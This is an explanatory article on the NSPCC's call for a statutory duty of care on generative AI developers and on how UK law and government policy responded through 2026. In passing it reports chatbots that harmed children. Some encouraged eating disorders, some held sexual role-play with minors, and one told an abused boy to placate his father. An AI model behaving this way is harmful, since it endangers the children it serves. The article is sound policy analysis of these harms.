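# The NSPCC's call for a statutory duty of care on generative AI developers

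## What did UK law leave uncovered when the NSPCC made its call?

The National Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children (NSPCC) is a British child protection charity that runs a helpline for adults worried about a child and Childline, a free counselling service for under-18s. In January 2025 it called on the UK government to place a statutory duty of care for children on companies that develop generative AI, software that produces new text, images, audio or video on request. Britain already had a law on children's online safety, the Online Safety Act 2023, which followed NSPCC campaigning for such a law under the slogan "Wild West Web". The charity's reasons for seeking a further duty so soon concern which companies the Act binds and at what stage of a product's development.

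The charity had turned publicly to AI a year earlier, in January 2024, when it announced a partnership with Common Sense Media, an American children's advocacy organisation that rates AI products for risk. The partners planned joint research, AI literacy lessons for schools, and advocacy towards governments and technology firms. The NSPCC's *New partnership as young people contact Childline about AI related sexual abuse* reported that most Childline conversations mentioning AI concerned sexual images of children that someone had generated, or had threatened to generate as blackmail. One 15-year-old described a fake nude showing her face and bedroom, which she thought a stranger had made from her Instagram pictures. A few children mentioned ChatGPT, usually because they wanted information or reassurance about something they had seen online. The charity said the numbers were still relatively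 low but published no figure, so the account doesn't show how common these harms were.

### What a duty of care is

A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to others. English judges developed the idea in negligence cases, where a court usually decides after someone has been injured and sued whether the defendant owed them a duty and breached it. When Parliament writes such a duty into an Act, it becomes statutory. The Occupiers' Liability Act 1957, for example, requires whoever controls premises to keep visitors reasonably safe, and to expect children to be less careful than adults. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect their staff so far as is reasonably practicable, and inspectors can step in before anyone is harmed. Both duties are broad, because Parliament set the standard and the people it protects but left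 the occupier or employer to work out which dangers matter.

The Online Safety Act also uses the phrase "duties of care" in its headings, as the law firm Bird & Bird's index *Navigating the Online Safety Act 2023* (2024) shows. These duties are much narrower than the phrase suggests, because each applies only to a particular type of service and to particular kinds of content. A company that does not provide one of those services has no duty under the Act, even if the harm is foreseeable.

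### How the Online Safety Act works

The *Online Safety Act 2023* covers three kinds of service. Section 3 defines a user-to-user service as one on which a user may encounter content that another user has generated, uploaded or shared, even if nobody actually shares anything and however small a part of the service such content makes up. A search service is one that is or includes a search engine, which in practice means a tool for searching more than one website or database. The third kind is a service that publishes pornographic images, video or audio. A service that fits several of these descriptions carries the duties of each, according to the *Overview of regulated services* from Ofcom, the communications regulator that enforces the Act. The Act also applies to foreign companies that have links with the UK, such as a significant number of British users.

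User-to-user and search services must assess the risk that people will encounter illegal content on them, such as child sexual abuse material, and take proportionate steps to reduce that risk. If children are likely to use the service, the provider must also assess content that is lawful but harmful to them. The government's *Online Safety Act* explainer (2025) lists the most harmful of this content as "primary priority content": pornography, and anything that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for self-harm, eating disorders or suicide. Bullying, serious violence and dangerous stunts are in a lower tier, and providers must ensure that children's access to this content is age-appropriate. Publishers of pornography essentially have one duty, which is to keep children out with highly effective age checks.

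Ofcom writes codes of practice on how to comply with the Online Safety Act. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most extreme cases, with a court's agreement, it can make payment firms, advertisers and internet providers stop working with a site. Ofcom judges companies on their processes. When an MP asked in April 2025 whether a good system was one that let through half of the harmful material or a fifth, Mark Bunting, Ofcom's director of online safety strategy delivery, replied that the Act sets no such standard and requires "robust processes".

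In January 2025, little of this was enforceable. The age-check duty on pornography publishers took effect on 17 January. Companies had until 16 March to finish their assessments of illegal content, and Ofcom could enforce those duties from the next day. The children's safety duties followed in the summer.

### One question, three chatbots

These definitions don't mention AI, so whether the Act covers a chatbot depends on what else the chatbot can do. Ofcom explained its interpretation in its *Open letter to UK online service providers regarding Generative AI and chatbots* (2024). It published the letter that November, after the death of an American teenager who had formed a relationship with a chatbot character, and after users of a chatbot platform created "virtual clones" of two dead British teenagers, Molly Russell and Brianna Ghey.

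Suppose a 14-year-old asks a chatbot in January 2025 how to go for days without eating, and the chatbot replies with encouragement and tips. The reply is probably lawful, but it is primary priority content.

The Act did not apply if the chatbot only conversed with the girl one to one and answered from what its model had already learned, because no other user could encounter the exchange and the chatbot searched no websites. Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) later listed three conditions for this exclusion: the chatbot does not let people interact with other users, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot generate pornographic content. The provider therefore owed the girl no risk assessment, age check or means of complaint, and would still owe her none that summer. The law firms CMS, in *UK weighs up tighter rules for AI chatbots amid child safety concerns*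 (2025), and Taylor Wessing, in *The applicability of the Online Safety Act to generative AI*, both give the companion app Replika as the likely example. If the app had been able to produce pornographic pictures, the provider would have had to check ages from 17 January. Sexual role-play in text alone would not have triggered that duty, which covers images, video and audio.

Ofcom treats a chatbot that searches the live web before it answers as a search service. The open letter describes almost this case, in which a user asks about health and the tool answers with live results from advice websites and patient forums. In January 2025 the provider had to be preparing its illegal content assessment for March. The duty most relevant to the girl's question, to minimise the risk of children encountering such material through search, would apply only from the summer. Even then, it is uncertain how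 much of the chatbot's answer the duties would cover. In *Grokking the Online Safety Act*, the legal scholar Cody Rei-Anderson (2026) argues that they cover at most the material the chatbot finds, not the text the model composes. On this argument, even the material it finds may be excluded, because the Act defines search results as a response to a request "made by the user" and here the chatbot does the searching. Taylor Wessing read the same definition more broadly, as covering more than copies of other people's pages, but doubted whether a chatbot company that relies on someone else's search engine provides a search service at all.

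Third, she might put her question to a character that another user has built and shared in the platform's library. Ofcom treats the platform as a user-to-user service and the character's replies as user-generated content. The timetable was the same as for search, but the eventual duty is stricter, because the provider must use proportionate systems to prevent children from encountering primary priority content. Rei-Anderson accepts that Ofcom can regulate such a platform but thinks its view of the content "questionable", because regulated content has to be content that another user may encounter, and a reply in a private chat goes to one person. Taylor Wessing note that section 55 of the Act treats what an automated tool produces as the content of the user who applied the tool. To that extent Ofcom's position looks the better of the two, because the character's maker is then one user and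 the girl who reads the reply is another. A court could still decide either way.

The same chatbot reply could therefore fall under a duty or under none, for reasons that have little to do with the danger to the child. It is hard to estimate how many children use chatbots that fall under no duty. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) gives the overall scale. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* reports that 81% of children aged 11 to 17 had used a chatbot in the previous six months, against 64% of adults, and that 35% of the child users did so daily. Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026) instead applies the 81% to all internet users aged 8 to 17. It says the survey covered 2,004 children in that age range and their parents in August and September 2026. Of the child users, 53% turned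 to chatbots for schoolwork and 9% for company or someone to talk to. Those doing homework presumably use mostly the big general assistants, which search the web and so are covered by the Act as Ofcom reads it. Children who want company are more likely to use a companion app, though many may well confide in the assistant that helps with their homework.

### What Ofcom told MPs in April 2025

Three months after the NSPCC's call, Ofcom publicly acknowledged the gap. On 29 April 2025 Dr Allison Gardner MP asked Bunting how the regulator was responding to generative AI. According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), he answered that the Act covered chatbots only in some circumstances, and that chatting with one was "probably not a form of interaction captured by the Act". The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, got him to confirm that large language models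 such as ChatGPT were in none of the categories Ofcom regulates, though he added that the Act would cover their output if someone shared it. She called this a large gap, and he agreed. Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, the minister who gave evidence after him, said that the Act did cover generative AI because its drafters had made it technology-neutral. Her official, Talitha Rowland, acknowledged that the coverage was "not totally comprehensive".

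On the day of the hearing, the Molly Rose Foundation, an online safety and suicide prevention charity, accused Ofcom of a "muddled and confused" response to chatbots. Its chief executive, Andy Burrows, was reacting to a Wall Street Journal report that Meta's chatbots would engage in romantic and sexual role-play with users, including children. Meta called the newspaper's testing manipulative and unrepresentative, but changed its products. Burrows complained that Ofcom had repeatedly declined to say whether chatbots could trigger the illegal content duties, according to The Independent's *Regulation of AI chatbots is 'muddled and confused', charity warns*.

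That was a little hard on Ofcom, which had explained in an open letter five months earlier which services were in scope. But Burrows had found a question that the letter leaves open. To treat content as illegal, a provider needs reasonable grounds to infer every element of a crime, including the state of mind behind it. Taylor Wessing point out that the Act does not settle whether a chatbot can have the required intent, or whether its output can be attributed to the intent of its provider or user. They see a further difficulty with chatbots that a social network runs itself, such as Meta's. The network is plainly a user-to-user service, but its duties concern content from users, not what its own chatbot writes.

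### Unregulated services and unregulated development

People often describe all this as a single loophole. There are really two gaps, and a cure for one would not cure the other.

The gap in services leaves the 14-year-old's conversations with a one-to-one chatbot outside the Act. This gap comes from the Act's definitions. Parliament could narrow it by adding to them, and in 2026 it gave ministers powers to amend the Act for that purpose. Until then, the definitions limited what Ofcom could do, even in a scandal. In February 2026, after people had used the chatbot Grok to make sexual deepfakes, Ofcom continued to investigate the social network X, where Grok also runs, but decided not to investigate xAI, which provides the standalone Grok app, over the same kind of material.

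The other gap is earlier, in the design and training of the model. The Act requires the company that runs a regulated service to consider how its features, including any chatbot within scope, might expose users to harm. But a developer that trains a model and licenses it to others, or releases it for anyone to download, has no duty under the Act to check the training data for abuse images, test what the model will produce, or hold back a model that fails the test. Ofcom's *Deepfake Defences* (2024) noted that the Act "predominantly applies to 'downstream' platforms". Ofcom urged "upstream" firms to evaluate their models and delay release where they had not dealt with the risks, but could not require them to do so. Taylor Wessing (2024) also quotes Ofcom as admitting that it would be "challenging to make inroads into tackling deepfakes without intervening upstream".

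The case of the girl who told Childline about the fake nude shows why this earlier stage matters. The criminal law applied to the stranger who made the picture, and once he posted it on a social network, that network would have duties to deal with it. If he used an online tool that could generate pornography, its provider would have to check users' ages. Those checks protect children from seeing such material, but they do not protect a child whose photograph an adult feeds into the tool. No part of the Act required the developer of the underlying model to make sure it could not produce the picture.

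In a July 2025 report, MPs on the UK Parliament committee that had questioned Bunting traced the problem to the Act's regulating "at a technology and content level, rather than based on principles or outcomes". Rei-Anderson goes further and doubts that new definitions alone would achieve much. The Act's risk assessments depend on how easily, quickly and widely content may spread, which suits posts on a social network. But a chatbot's reply to a lonely child need not spread at all, and a long run of replies may do damage even if no single reply would count as harmful content.

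## What did the NSPCC's research find, and what did it ask for?

On 28 January 2025, the NSPCC called for a duty of care and published *Viewing Generative AI and children's safety in the round*, a report on how generative AI harms children and what could prevent it. For the report, the legal and technology consultancy AWO interviewed experts in two phases and ran a workshop. The experts included child safety specialists, policymakers and people from companies that develop generative AI. The NSPCC also consulted 11 people aged 13 to 16 from Voice of Online Youth, its teenage advisory panel on online safety, and drew on what children had told Childline.

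*Generative AI and Child Safety*, by Botton, Harrington and colleagues, gives a longer account of AWO's research, mainly of the remedies the experts proposed. The NSPCC offers the study for download beside the January 2025 report but dates it 2026. One of its six authors, Lewis Keller, is a policy officer at the NSPCC, so the study is partly the charity's own work.

According to the footnotes of *Over three quarters of the UK public want child safety checks* (2025), the NSPCC's press release for the report, the charity asked AWO to identify both "evidenced and hypothetical risks". The resulting list may therefore mix harms that children have already suffered with harms that experts expect, and the release does not distinguish between them.

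### The seven risks

Botton and colleagues describe several ways generative AI can harm a child. The child may see harmful AI-generated content, make it, appear in it as a deepfake (a realistic fake image, video or voice), or become the target of someone using AI. The NSPCC sorts the harms into seven risks, most of which existed long before AI.

Sexual grooming is one of these. Adults who groom children online have always lied about who they are, and AI makes the lie easier to support. Quinn's *NSPCC Warns of GenAI's Growing Risk to UK Children* reports the charity's finding that offenders alter photographs of themselves to look younger or a different gender, then use them to build a fake child's profile. They then use generated voice and video to pose as a friend or romantic partner, much as fraudsters do in adult romance scams. Some of the people who create these personas are children.

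Sexual harassment and bullying overlap, because a deepfake can be used for either. A classmate who wants to humiliate someone can now do it with an ordinary photograph instead of a real intimate picture. Even an image that isn't sexual can do damage. Quinn also cites research by Internet Matters, another British children's charity, in which over half of teenagers thought a deepfake nude of them would be worse than a real one, perhaps because they can at least decide not to take a real one.

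Financial extortion has changed in a similar way. A blackmailer once had to persuade a child to send a nude, and can now make one from a picture of the child's face. The NSPCC illustrates this with a 14-year-old boy who contacted Childline. He had been asked for pictures by a girl he was talking to and, not wanting to show who he was, sent his friend's face on an AI-made body. She put the face on a naked body and threatened to post it unless he paid her £50. He had no means of sending money online and felt unable to tell his parents. His friend, whose face it was, had apparently taken no part in any of this. (Childline's published accounts come from real contacts but are not necessarily the children's exact words.)

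Offenders also use image generators to produce child sexual abuse material, with or without a photograph of a real child. Bancroft (2025) reports in *Criminals using AI images to extort children, new NSPCC chief says* that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline that finds such material and gets it removed, identified 3,152 AI abuse images on one dark web forum in a month. Some offenders make these images with models trained on photographs of earlier abuse, so the new images may exploit past victims again.

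The charity's category of harmful content is very wide, covering false information in social media feeds, violent images, and chatbots that give bad medical advice or steer children towards self-harm and eating disorders. A 12-year-old girl told Childline that ChatGPT had said she might have anxiety or depression, and that she had begun to think so. She was worried because she had no way of judging the answer. It is hard to tell from her account whether it was wrong or did her any harm.

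The release gives no example of the remaining risk, harmful adverts and recommendations. The fear is presumably that a system that learns a child's interests and weak points could produce advertising to fit them.

In the first five of these risks a person uses AI against a child, while in the last two the product itself may do the harm. The difference matters for a duty of care because a company can fairly easily accept responsibility for what its own chatbot tells a child, but holding it responsible for what a blackmailer does with its product is more contentious. English negligence law is generally slow to hold one party responsible for harm that another deliberately causes, so Parliament will probably have to create any general obligation on developers to guard against misuse.

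### What Childline's figures can show

Childline has received contacts about AI since 2019, three years before ChatGPT's release. Six weeks after the NSPCC's report, Bancroft published a count of 178 counselling sessions "last year" (presumably 2024) in which AI-related phrases came up. The main concerns included mental health, online bullying and sexual abuse, school, and friendships. Some children talked about AI therapists or role-play with a chatbot.

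Sessions that mentioned AI were a small share of Childline's total. The NSPCC's *More than half of all Childline counselling sessions support children* reports 82,882 sessions on mental and emotional health in the year to March 2025, or 52% of all Childline's support. That implies about 159,000 sessions in total, so AI came up in roughly one in 900.

The 178 is also a count of mentions, not of harms. To count sessions that mention a particular platform, the NSPCC searches counsellors' written notes for keywords. If it counted AI the same way, the 178 would include a child who mentioned a chatbot in passing and miss a child who did not realise a picture was fake.

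*Children Are Turning To AI Chatbots For Mental Health Support* (Martin, 2026) reports 367 Childline sessions mentioning AI between April and September 2025, over four times as many as in the same months of 2024. Just over half, 191, were about wellbeing, including some with children who used chatbots for support. According to the NSPCC, Childline's sessions on online harms of every kind rose by only 30% in 2025/26, so a general increase in such sessions cannot explain the jump. But children's use of chatbots was also growing quickly, and more mentions of AI do not show that chatbots had become more dangerous or that AI caused the children's distress.

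The expert interviews are good for finding out what can go wrong and what people in the field think might help, but they do not measure how common any of the seven harms is. The 11 teenagers could explain what worried them and who they thought should deal with it, but as members of a charity's online safety panel, they are hardly typical of their age group.

This weakness matters less for a duty of care than for some other policies. The duty depends on whether harm is foreseeable, and expert opinion backed by real cases is decent evidence that it is. Prevalence becomes important when deciding which precautions are then reasonable, because that depends on how likely and how serious the harm is and what it costs to prevent. The research gives Parliament little evidence on these points.

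### The 27 solutions

The NSPCC identifies 27 technical, educational, legislative and policy solutions. It describes them as what is available now and wants people to treat them as a minimum, with better ones to follow.

Its main technical example is removing child sexual abuse material from developers' training data. Developers can do part of this by comparing each image with a list of digital fingerprints, known as hashes, of images that analysts have already confirmed as abuse. The method is accurate but finds only known images. Removing all abuse material would still not fully solve the problem, because a model trained on ordinary photographs of children and on adult pornography may be able to combine the two.

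The charity also wants developers to assess the risks of each model before they release it. They would work out how people might misuse the model, try to make it produce harmful output, and fix any faults or hold the model back. The most obvious test is to check whether the model will produce an abuse image, but in January 2025 a developer that did this risked committing a crime, because making such an image is illegal in Britain.

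One member of Voice of Online Youth thought that many of the problems could be solved if companies filtered the information they gave to AI and knew it "to be correct". This is a reasonable reply to the 12-year-old's worry about ChatGPT, but it is much harder than removing known images, because there is no list of every false statement on the internet and a model trained only on true statements can still produce false ones.

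Other proposals concern how companies run themselves. Quinn lists proper governance of training data, openness about how companies use it, and audits and risk assessments that involve child safety experts. For education, the NSPCC wants decision-makers to work with children to write guidance on using generative AI safely. The legislative proposals include the duty of care and powers for regulators to enforce child protection measures.

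Companies could already adopt most of the technical measures without a new law. The duty is meant to deal with companies that don't. It would also let each developer choose its own precautions, as employers do under health and safety law. If the 27 measures were written into an Act instead, they would soon be out of date.

### The Savanta poll

The charity presented the research alongside a poll and took the headline of its press release from the poll. The polling company Savanta questioned 3,356 UK adults online between 22 and 30 June 2024 and weighted the answers by region and gender. It found that 89% had some level of concern that generative AI "may be unsafe for children". When asked to choose, 78% preferred safety checks on new products, even if they caused delays, to a speedy release without them.

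The sample is large enough and 78% is a big majority, but the wording makes both results easy to get. "Some level of concern" covers parents who are slightly uneasy as well as those who are alarmed. The question about products offered a choice between checks with a possible delay and no checks at all, and few people will say they want an unchecked product around children. Savanta did not ask in either question whether the checks should be a legal obligation, who should do them, or how long a delay would be acceptable. The poll is good evidence that the public would not object to safety checks in principle, but much weaker evidence of support for a statutory duty of care.

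### The four demands

The NSPCC asked for four "urgent actions":

1. Generative AI companies should adopt a duty of care themselves, by putting children's safety, protection and rights first when they design and develop products.
2. The government should legislate to place a statutory duty of care on those companies.
3. Children's needs and experiences should be central to decisions about the design, development and deployment of generative AI.
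4. The government, universities and regulators should invest in research on the risks and on policies to deal with them.

The charity addressed all four to the government, although the first is plainly a job for companies. Only the statutory duty would bind anyone.

The NSPCC also called on the government to slow down its AI action plans until the duty was law. Ministers had published the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a programme to expand the use of AI across the economy and public services, about two weeks earlier. This was the charity's most provocative request and its least developed. It appears in the summary at the top of the press release but is not one of the four actions. The charity did not explain whether it wanted to delay the whole programme, including data centres, or only new products that children might use.

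Generative AI companies would owe the duty of care to children from the design stage. It would therefore apply to the training and testing of models, which the Online Safety Act largely does not cover. Because the NSPCC referred to children's safety in general, the duty would presumably also protect a child who had never used the product, such as the girl whose Instagram pictures a stranger turned into a fake nude.

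The first difficulty is that the NSPCC's published recommendations do not explain how generative AI companies would share the responsibility when several of them contribute to the same harm. Suppose a large developer trains an image model and releases it with open weights, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. A small firm retrains it on pornography. An app maker builds the altered model into a "nudify" app, and a schoolboy uses the app on a picture of a classmate. All three businesses could be generative AI companies. The app maker is closest to the harm and could block the picture, but it may be tiny, anonymous and abroad. The original developer is easier to find, but it cannot see what people do with a downloaded model or recall it, so almost everything the duty could require of it would have to happen before release, when it can only guess at later uses.

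The recommendations also leave enforcement open. They call for legislation that empowers "regulatory bodies", but don't name Ofcom or any other regulator, and they set no penalties. They also don't say whether a family could sue, or whether a company would have to take reasonable steps or meet a stricter standard. Parliament would have to decide these points anyway, but until it does, nobody can estimate what the duty would cost or how many children it would protect.

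### How the wording changed

Chris Sherwood, who became the NSPCC's chief executive at the start of 2025, repeated the demand in the interview with Bancroft that March. He thought generative AI could be "much more pernicious than social media has been". The six-point plan for children that he was about to launch in Parliament also included a request for new legislation on AI.

In September 2025 the charity changed its wording slightly. The Internet Watch Foundation's *‘Disturbing’ AI-generated child sexual abuse images found on hidden chatbot website* (2025) quotes Sherwood as saying that the government "must implement a statutory duty of care to children for AI developers". A developer is normally the company that trains or builds a model or product, not one that only offers it to users, so the new phrase is strictly narrower than "generative AI companies". Sherwood probably did not intend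 to exclude anyone, since he was responding to the discovery of a website whose owners and users had both created chatbots.

By 2026 the charity was mostly asking for specific protections. In February, Sherwood said in a statement for the UK Government's *PM: “No platform gets a free pass”* (2026), a press release about new online safety measures, that he wanted "platforms, devices, and AI tools" to do more to stop harmful content at its source. Keller told Martin that the NSPCC's priority for the government's consultation on children's lives online was to stop child users from having personalised encounters with AI chatbots. He also wanted Ofcom to work with the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, on precautions specific to chatbots. In May, as the consultation was about to close, the NSPCC demanded age ratings, an end to addictive design, and "the full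 force of the law" to block illegal and harmful content, including on AI.

The month after Parliament passed the Crime and Policing Act, Sherwood explained in The House's *Children must not be collateral damage in the race to AI* (2026) why criminal law would not be enough. He welcomed the Act's ban on AI tools designed to make child sexual abuse material. But he also described a 16-year-old boy whose father shouted at him and kicked him. When the boy asked an AI chatbot what to do, it told him to stay calm and not provoke his father. No offender had misused the chatbot, and a ban on abuse tools would not have changed its reply. Sherwood asked for a regulatory framework to cover "the full spectrum of AI-driven harm".

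After the consultation closed, the NSPCC's *How can we help make children safe online?* (2026) set out the charity's next steps. The NSPCC wanted platforms to prove that they were safe and suitable for children before children could use them, and companies to build safety into "every device, platform and AI tool". Requiring this proof is in one way stricter than a duty of care, because a company would have to provide it before admitting any children. The detailed proposals, however, concern age limits on services, similar to film ratings, and effective age checks.

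The words "duty of care" do not appear in the February statement, Sherwood's article or the new campaign page. The change may be tactical, since the charity was answering a consultation about what children do online. Still, the two approaches protect different children. Proof of safety before use would help the children who use a product, but, like age checks, it would not help a child whose picture an adult feeds into an image generator. Safety built into every AI tool might protect that child too, if the law put the obligation on whoever trained the model. The 2026 campaign is less explicit on that point than the January 2025 demand was.

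## How did the government respond?

### Two answers in Parliament

Ministers answered two written questions about the NSPCC's proposals without accepting the case for a duty of care. In the first, on 6 February 2025, nine days after the charity published its report, an MP asked what the findings meant for government policy. Feryal Clark, a minister in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, replied the following week and did not mention a duty of care. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), she said that services within the Online Safety Act had to remove illegal content and keep harmful content away from children, even when AI had made it. She also promised a law against AI tools designed to generate child sexual abuse material. Both points were accurate, but the first left out one-to-one chatbots and the second was about offenders.

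In January 2026 an MP asked about the merits of a statutory duty of care on generative AI companies. Kanishka Narayan, a junior minister in the same department, replied that AI systems in the UK "are regulated at the point of use", under data protection, competition, equality and other laws. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that he listed the three kinds of generative AI service that the Online Safety Act covers. He added that the government was considering whether chatbots needed further rules.

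Narayan gave no reasons for regulating AI this way, but there is a reasonable argument for it. The same model may help a pupil with fractions and help an adult pose as a 13-year-old, and the company that trained it cannot foresee every use. A regulator that already oversees hospitals or social networks knows the dangers there and can write rules to address them.

That only works if there is a rule at the point of use. The Online Safety Act had no such rule for the 14-year-old using the one-to-one chatbot. The other laws he named help her very little. Data protection law applies to training, because developers need a lawful basis for using personal data, including photographs. But it mainly governs how a company handles the data, not whether a chatbot's advice is safe for a child.

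The argument for regulating AI at the point of use also fits badly with the precautions the NSPCC had in mind, such as cleaning training data and holding back a dangerous model, because developers have to take them before anyone uses the product. When a stranger feeds a girl's Instagram picture into an image generator, he is the user, so rules about use amount largely to the criminal law, which he has already decided to ignore. Point-of-use regulation is more convincing for a firm that turns somebody else's model into a "nudify" app, since that firm chose the use and could stop it.

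### New offences and permission to test

The law Clark had promised became part of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026. Section 72 makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image-generator", meaning anything made or adapted for creating sexual abuse images of children, including a program, a file or an online service. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

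Offenders usually start with an ordinary model and train it further on abuse images or on pictures of one child. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a factsheet on the new offences, describes a webpage linking to models of this kind that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims. It also reports that the Internet Watch Foundation identified 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025. The percentage increase given in the factsheet implies a total of about 13 the year before.

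A person can commit this offence before anyone has made an image, so the government did act earlier than the point of use, but it did not go as far back as the original developer. According to the factsheet, the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" because it targets people who optimise models specifically for abuse images. A general-purpose model that can produce such an image is not normally "made or adapted" for that use. The maker of a nudify app may face more legal risk, since the Act also contains an offence for AI tools that generate intimate images. Both offences apply to companies as well as individuals, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* (2026).

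Websites that host other people's models come closest to having a duty. A host is safe from prosecution if it did not know that a user's file was an image-generator and promptly removed the file once it knew. The section does not require hosts to search for such files.

The Act also extends a ban on "paedophile manuals" to cover guidance on making AI abuse images. Possessing guidance on sexually abusing children has been a crime since 2015, but the definition left out AI images. In March 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation found a guide to making abuse images with a mainstream image generator.

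The most useful change for developers is a law that lets ministers authorise organisations to test whether a model will produce abuse images. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as candidates. For authorised testers, the change removes the legal risk that had stood in the way of the NSPCC's proposed checks before release. But the power permits testing without requiring it, so developers can still release untested models.

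These changes have also been slow to take effect. The law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) notes that only some provisions came into force on 29 June. The image-generator offence was still not in force in July, about 17 months after Clark promised it.

### The Grok affair and the illegal content duties

Ministers changed their position on chatbots less than four weeks after Narayan's answer. On 16 February 2026, after people used Grok to make and share intimate images without consent, Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced that he would make all chatbot providers comply with the illegal content duties in the Online Safety Act. He also promised powers to act faster on the findings of an upcoming consultation about children's lives online.

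Sherwood welcomed both promises in the UK Government press release, saying that much of the package "mirrors what we have been pressing for" and would, if ministers delivered it quickly, protect children far better than a blanket ban on social media for under-16s. The government had never before agreed to impose new obligations on chatbot companies.

The government carried out the first promise through section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which allows ministers to amend the Online Safety Act by regulations. Parliament can approve or reject these regulations but cannot normally amend them. The section itself imposes no duty on chatbot companies. Ministers may use it to place the illegal content duties on any "AI service", defined as an internet service that can generate AI content, even if that is only a small part of the service. Providers would then have to assess the risk of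 illegal output and take steps to reduce it. Ministers may also require them to report child sexual abuse material, and may give Ofcom power to fine them.

*Online Safety Act 2.0* (2026), a note by the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation written while the bill was before Parliament, called these powers "extremely wide" because ministers could rewrite almost any part of the 2023 Act without a new Act. The only limit the reviewer found was that the changes must be connected with reducing the risk of harm from illegal AI-generated content, or from the use of AI services to commit or facilitate the 2023 Act's "priority offences", which include child sexual abuse and terrorism.

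Within that limit, the power is the closest the government has come to the NSPCC's proposal. Regulations may cover the design of an AI service as well as its operation. A company such as OpenAI, which trains the models behind ChatGPT and runs the service, would be a provider and would have to consider both. If an offender used an image generator to build a fake child's profile for grooming, the generator's provider could also have duties relating to that use. The regulations could settle whether a chatbot can have criminal intent, because ministers may change the definitions and the provisions on bots and automated tools.

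It is less clear that the duties would cover a company that only publishes a model for others to download, because it doesn't obviously provide an internet service that generates anything. The duties would probably fall on whoever runs the model, but that may be an offender using his own computer, who provides no service to anyone.

The other weakness is that the power covers only illegal content, so the new duties would probably not cover the reply that the 14-year-old received. Sherwood made a similar objection in his May 2026 article for The House, calling the Act's measures "nowhere near enough" and arguing that "we cannot regulate AI only at the point where it becomes criminal". One of his examples was a 17-year-old girl who told Childline that she used AI to count calories to stay "in a certain bracket". Her case also shows why regulating legal content is hard, because counting calories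 is an ordinary use of a chatbot and the provider could recognise the danger only if it knew something about her age and state of mind.

### A power over children's access

Parliament gave ministers the faster powers in the Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026, also passed in April. Part 3, *Online safety etc*, lets ministers require providers of specified internet services to stop children using a service, or particular functions of it, to protect them from a risk of harm. The law firm Reed Smith warns companies in *UK government gains a faster route to regulation on online safety* that "far-reaching requirements" could now follow without a new Act.

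This power does not depend on illegality, so ministers could use it to protect the 14-year-old. It works by restricting what children can access. Ministers could use it to block her from a companion app or turn off some of the app's features, but it was not written to make a developer clean its training data or test its model.

The consultation *Growing up in the online world* opened on 2 March 2026 and ran for just over 12 weeks. Its 116,211 participants included more than 54,000 parents and 14,000 children. Most participants chose to take part, so the large majorities in favour of restrictions probably overstate public feeling, although the government also polled representative samples. Still, 95% of respondents to the parents' consultation wanted limits on what chatbots could do, as did 74% of respondents aged 16 to 21.

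The government announced its main decisions on 15 June. The best known was a ban on social media companies offering their services to under-16s, which Sherwood had hoped the February measures would make unnecessary. *Growing up in the online world* (2026), a progress statement from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, set out two rules for chatbots. Under-18s will not be able to use chatbots whose primary purpose is to provide sexual relationships. Children will still be able to use general-purpose chatbots, but users will have to prove that they are over 18 to use features that enable sexually explicit interaction.

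These rules would close part of the gap in services by extending age checks to sexual role-play in text, which is much of what a romantic companion app offers. The NSPCC had raised this problem in the consultation, citing a 13-year-old girl who told Childline that she had seen far more explicit things online but that "roleplaying about it feels more real".

### Breaks for under-18s

The government published the rest of its decisions in July, in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's full response to the consultation (2026). The response's third chapter sets one new obligation for chatbot companies, to introduce regular breaks for all users under 18. The government has not decided how long or how frequent the breaks will be, and will take advice from an expert panel chaired by Professor Russell Viner. Chatbots typically used in business or customer service will be exempt,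 and later regulations will define which others are covered.

The aim is to stop children spending too long with chatbots and becoming attached to them. Breaks may help with the first problem but look weak against the second, because a child can return after ten minutes to the same affectionate character. Of those who answered the full consultation, 80% saw particular risks in chatbots that mimic friendship. The NSPCC's priority had been to stop children having personalised encounters with chatbots at all. The government said it was cautious because human-like chatbots have benefits in some supervised settings, such as practising a foreign language. Those benefits are a good reason to exempt language tutors, but a poor reason to let companion apps act as a child's friend.

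The government's response is vaguer on mental health. It will "work with regulators" on chatbots that give harmful advice, and may ban children from some of them if other measures fail. The medicines regulator can already act against a chatbot that claims to diagnose, treat or manage a mental health condition, but a general assistant such as ChatGPT, which the worried 12-year-old had consulted, does not claim to do any of these.

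The government also promised to act "swiftly" on the chatbots still outside the illegal content duties, though it thought the Act already covered most chatbots popular with children. It expected to lay the first regulations, on social media, before Parliament by the end of 2026, and others within a year of the July response. The chatbot rules may therefore not reach Parliament until the summer of 2027.

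### After the change of government

Labour stayed in office after the change of government in the summer of 2026, but new ministers took over online safety. On 8 September, Lisa Nandy, Secretary of State for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, promised MPs that the government would now act "more quickly and more decisively" on nude images (Hansard, *Online Safety*, 2026). In June, the government had given technology companies three months to plan how phones and tablets would stop children taking, sharing or viewing them. Nandy said Apple and Google had offered significant commitments, but she judged them too weak for the scale of the problem. She therefore announced a new law requiring protections on devices, and said that apps used by children would also have to block nudity (Nandy, *Lisa Nandy's statement on protecting children online*, 2026).

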